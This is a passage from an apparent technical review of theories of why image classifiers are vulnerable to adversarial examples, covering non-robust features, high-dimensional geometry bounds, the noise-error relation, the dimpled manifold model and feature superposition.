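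The 25 transferable directions need not correspond to 25 different features, since they can all rely on the same one. The explanation more firmly predicts that directions should transfer if they follow patterns in the data, but not if they follow quirks of one network.

#### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can deliberately find the second kind. The attack pushes one ResNet-18 towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other ResNet-18s correct. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, it succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for PGD. On a newly trained network, PGD's examples produced the intended wrong class 52.1% of the time, while Nakkiran's did so 0.8% of the time.

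Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed wrong class:

| Perturbations in the training images | Accuracy on the correct labels | Agreement with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to associate the visible content of the images with the wrong labels, as one would expect if the perturbations contained no useful pattern. Almost every image therefore has both adversarial examples whose perturbations contain a useful pattern and ones whose perturbations don't, within the same size limit.

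A toy problem supports the same point. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. After a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

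Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones a new network learned nothing from, which strengthens the link between transfer and non-robust features. The reply is fair, but it means their theory explains only some adversarial examples. If bugs are as easy to find as Nakkiran's success rate suggests, removing every non-robust feature from the data would not make a network safe. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, separating examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a particular set of weights.

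#### How much the relabelling experiment proves

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network trained on unaltered images that are all mislabelled can also do well on the original test set. The relabelling result can therefore be read as one case of a more general effect, in which a network learns from another model's errors. Some of the accuracy in that result may then not depend on properties specific to adversarial perturbations.

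Another concern is that PGD might add a little visible, robust information about the new class to each image. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that this happens to a small extent when the new classes are random. It is less of a concern in the version with a fixed wrong class, because its robust features still favour the original class and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on them in four ways. Three of these were self-supervised, meaning that the network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They then used a linear classifier on top of the network to measure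 what it had learned. Relative to training on ordinary images, the worst score of the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between different training methods. These findings change the description of the features more than the explanation of attacks, because a supervised classifier that relies on fragile patterns to predict labels is vulnerable whether or not those patterns would help another kind of network fill in a missing patch.

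Their more damaging finding is that networks trained on the "robust" datasets have little robustness against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Supervised networks reached at most 18.93% accuracy with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and self-supervised networks were close to zero with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value. Cleaning the data is evidently not enough, so some of the weakness must come from the models and their training.

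Perturbations that look like noise may also be more meaningful than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the visible, robust ones. If so, a training set cannot cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones.

### Errors that high-dimensional geometry brings close

A different line of work starts from the fact that no useful classifier is perfect. In a space with many dimensions, even if errors are rare, almost every input can lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

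#### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies adversarial examples on an artificial problem with 500 dimensions. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. Because the researchers define the data exactly, they can restrict their search for errors to the two spheres. Their attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the correct label never changes.

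A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. In 500 dimensions, at least 95% of the sphere is inside a given hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. A set of errors must be extremely small to stay away from most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model's error rate on the sphere is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

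Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For d = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. The bound applies to every classifier, linear or not. The networks that the researchers trained came close to it, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

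A second network shows how a strongly nonlinear model can have such errors. It squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The classifier is perfect only if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. Wrong coefficients mostly cancel out, and the classifier is almost always right. An attacker can instead move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, until the sum exceeds 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside the allowed range, although the network made no errors on 20 million random points.

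With 50 million training points, however, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres. Vulnerability is therefore avoidable on this problem, although high dimension makes a small remaining error rate much more harmful than it would be in two or three dimensions.

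#### A bound for images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

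Here U measures how concentrated the class is, as its highest density relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. If the class is uniform, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of its images, regardless of the number of pixels. On an ImageNet photograph, a length of 1 is about 0.66 gray levels per pixel value.

The main objection to the argument is that real images are far from uniformly distributed. Suppose the images of one MNIST digit were spread evenly over only half the range of each pixel. U would then be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3, or a third of the full range per pixel. A change that large can turn one digit into another. Actual digits are much more concentrated than this. The guarantee is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm, where only values of ε below 1 matter.

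Shafahi and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a class of images in which robustness has no fundamental link to dimension, and conclude that the data distribution is the primary cause of vulnerability. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, restates the sphere bound in its chapter on robustness and similarly concludes that this geometry is probably not enough by itself to explain practical adversarial examples.

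People are another counter-example to the idea that the distribution of photographs makes every classifier vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues point out that people classify the same photographs without being fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and run PGD on it. Adversarially trained networks are better evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues cite them to argue that geometry cannot fully explain a vulnerability that training partly removes.

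Researchers still use isoperimetric inequalities, the tool behind these bounds, when they know the distribution. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies them to convolutional networks with random weights.

#### From errors under noise to a nearby error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors on adversarial images and errors on images with random noise are two signs of the same phenomenon. The errors on noisy images are easy to measure.

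The relation is exact when the errors near an image x fill a half-space, which means that the decision boundary is flat. Let ρ be the distance from x to this boundary, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image is misclassified when it exceeds ρ, so the error rate under noise is

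μ = Φ(−ρ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

ρ = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

The whole noise vector has a length of about σ√d, which is about 38.8 for an ImageNet photograph with noise of σ = 0.1. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is only 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 away, which is 167 times closer. The 1% error rate is enough to explain why an error is this close.

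The formula also shows why robustness is hard to gain this way. The network would have to reduce its error rate under the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to double the distance to the nearest error.

Published measurements agree with the formula to within an order of magnitude. For noise of 23.5 gray levels, the formula gives error rates of about 2% to 16% when applied to the DeepFool distances given earlier for ImageNet classifiers. The older networks in the ImageNet transfer experiments had error rates of 14% to 33% under such noise. Only a rough match can be expected, because the networks are different and the distances are medians.

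If the boundary is curved, the formula no longer holds for x itself. But for any set of errors with the same μ, at least half of the noisy copies still lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This is because, among all sets with a given probability under normal noise, a half-space is furthest from the remaining points.

For a flat boundary, the noise error rate even predicts the direction count:

k ≈ (ε / (σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)))²

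An MNIST digit with 16 adversarial directions at a budget of 5 has a boundary distance of 1.25, so the network should misclassify about 0.6% of copies of that digit with added noise of σ = 0.5. Comparing this predicted rate with the measured rate for each digit would test whether the boundary is flat over the whole budget, without computing a second gradient.

The noise argument is an awkward alternative to the linearity explanation because its simplest form assumes a linear boundary. Ilyas and colleagues object that the argument derives adversarial examples from errors under noise but does not explain why networks make those errors.

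### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the idea that real images lie close to a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They propose that training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. The boundary first moves very close to the manifold, usually quickly. It then develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side, and this phase is usually slow.

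In a two-dimensional example, all images lie on a horizontal line, with the two classes alternating at a spacing of 1. The decision boundary stays close to this line, passing 0.05 above each image of the first class and 0.05 below each image of the second. It crosses the line halfway between neighbours. An attacker has to move an image 0.5 along the line to change its label, but only 0.05 vertically.

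The model thus explains why adversarial perturbations exist. They would look like noise because they point in directions in which real images do not vary, and they would be tiny because training only has to make the dimples deep enough to get the labels right. Boundary tilting has a similar effect, but the boundary is straight and leans towards the data instead of bending around each image.

Shamir and Melamed tested the model on low-dimensional synthetic data and on natural images, and reported that perturbations along the manifold have very different properties from perturbations away from it. The earlier FGSM experiment with artificial circles, in which attacks pointed away from the data, is consistent with the model.

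Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, which counts against any claim that such examples must lie off the data manifold. But a sphere in 500-dimensional space is itself 499-dimensional, so only one direction at each point leads off the manifold. Photographs are thought to vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the result limits the dimpled manifold model but does not refute it for images.

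The relabelling experiment raises another problem, because it showed that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that help a new network classify real photographs. The perturbations therefore cannot consist entirely of movement in directions unrelated to the classes. Nakkiran suggests that the gradient has one component along the image manifold, which carries features, and another, more random component that points away from the manifold. PGD follows both. Nakkiran's own attack was designed to follow only the second, and it succeeded almost as often, which suggests that the gap between boundary and data can be enough for an attack.

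If each dimple in the dimpled manifold model is wide compared with the budget, the boundary is nearly flat there and the linear formula applies. At a budget of 0.2 and a distance of 0.05, the formula gives 16 directions, provided there are enough dimensions off the data. The model also predicts that an attacker confined to the data would find none at the same budget. This could be tested on a real dataset by restricting the GAAS candidates to the directions in which the training images vary most. The count should fall sharply if the dimpled manifold model is right, and much less if attacks mostly reverse patterns that real images contain.

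### Features that share dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it stores them as directions that are not perpendicular. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so features that share dimensions rarely appear together, although an attacker can make them do so.

#### Three features in two dimensions

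If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the layer holds the sum h of all the a_i v_i. The network reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. For directions of length 1, this gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i·v_j)

with the sum running over all the other features. The first term is the true strength, and the sum is interference.

Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, each of which is evidence for its own class:

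- v₁ = (1, 0)
- v₂ = (0, 1)
- v₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Features 1 and 2 do not interfere with each other, but feature 3 overlaps with both. An input that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, gives readings of 1, 0 and 0.6, so the network correctly chooses class 1.

To make it choose class 3, the attacker has to close the gap of 0.4 between the first and third readings. The smallest change that does this alters each feature's strength in proportion to the dot product of the feature's direction with v₃ − v₁. These dot products are −0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, so feature 2 changes the most, although it belongs to neither class 1 nor class 3. A change of length 0.41 takes the strengths from (1, 0, 0) to (0.83, 0.33, 0.17). The first and third readings are then both 0.93, and any further step in the same direction gives class 3, even though feature 1 is still by far the strongest and feature 3 is the weakest.

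If the layer had three dimensions and kept the features perpendicular, the attacker would have to make feature 3 as strong as feature 1, which takes a change of length 0.71. That change would alter the input's true class. In this example, where every step is linear, superposition shortens the distance to the boundary by a factor of √3, and the linear formula gives three times as many directions.

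#### Interventions in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They used a toy network from Elhage and colleagues (2022) that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. The network stores more features when each is rarer in the training data, so they controlled superposition by varying this rarity across 30 networks. They measured vulnerability as the reconstruction error after an adversarial perturbation a tenth as long as the average input.

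Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a marked dip when the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Conversely, training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition for features of a given rarity. In the pair of networks compared in detail, interference between features was on average twice as strong in the non-robust network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

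*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) used a toy classifier in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence in the input, which made it possible to check that an attack had changed the network's prediction but not the correct class. The perturbations that PGD found matched the ones predicted from the stored directions, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. This agreement is to be expected because the network was linear and the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD should find in any linear network.

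Their other interventions are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes stayed perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Adding classes without enlarging the layer steadily lowered robust accuracy. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

They also changed how often features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. The data determine transfer here, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, but they do so by determining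 how the network arranges its features.

#### Beyond toy models

The evidence is weaker for real networks. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time. Reconstruction improved as the ResNet-18 became more robust, and the researchers could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. But non-robust features could also explain this result. A network that has learned to ignore fragile patterns has less to represent, so its output should be easier to rebuild even if interference does not cause adversarial examples.

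They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last stage of the network, while FGSM examples activated only 2% more. Attacks with many steps may exploit interference in deep layers more fully. But an attack probably doesn't need a large rise in active features to succeed, since single-step attacks like FGSM often fool undefended ImageNet networks.

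Stevinson and colleagues intervened on larger networks. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step of vision transformers and measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that a CIFAR-10 transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

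These results show that interference shapes attacks when a network has too few dimensions. But undefended CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool even without a bottleneck, and the low correlations imply that overlap between the final class directions cannot be the main reason in those networks, although features in earlier layers may interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

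### Rivals to linearity and refinements of it

Few of these explanations are direct alternatives to linearity. The dimpled manifold model is one, at least over distances greater than the width of a dimple, because it attributes vulnerability to a boundary that bends around the data. The sphere results are evidence against the claim that linearity is necessary, since they hold for any classifier and include an ellipsoidal boundary with adversarial examples. The noise argument, in its half-space form, is consistent with linearity because it describes a consequence of a flat boundary.

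Non-robust features, superposition, boundary tilting and the growth of gradients with input size can all operate in an exactly linear classifier, and they explain why its weights make it easy to fool. With non-robust features, a weight is large because a faint pattern predicts the label. With superposition, a class score responds to unrelated features because they share dimensions with the class. Goodfellow's argument needs an explanation of this kind because linearity alone does not determine how steeply a score changes with the input.

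Counting directions could help distinguish between the last two explanations, interference and non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with bottlenecks of different widths, and the accuracy of these networks on ordinary images varied less with width than the transformers' accuracy did. The training data, and therefore the predictive patterns in the images, were the same throughout. If interference is the main cause of vulnerability, GAAS should find more directions as the bottleneck narrows. If non-robust features are the main cause, the count should stay about the same, or fall if the narrower network has to drop some of the fainter patterns.
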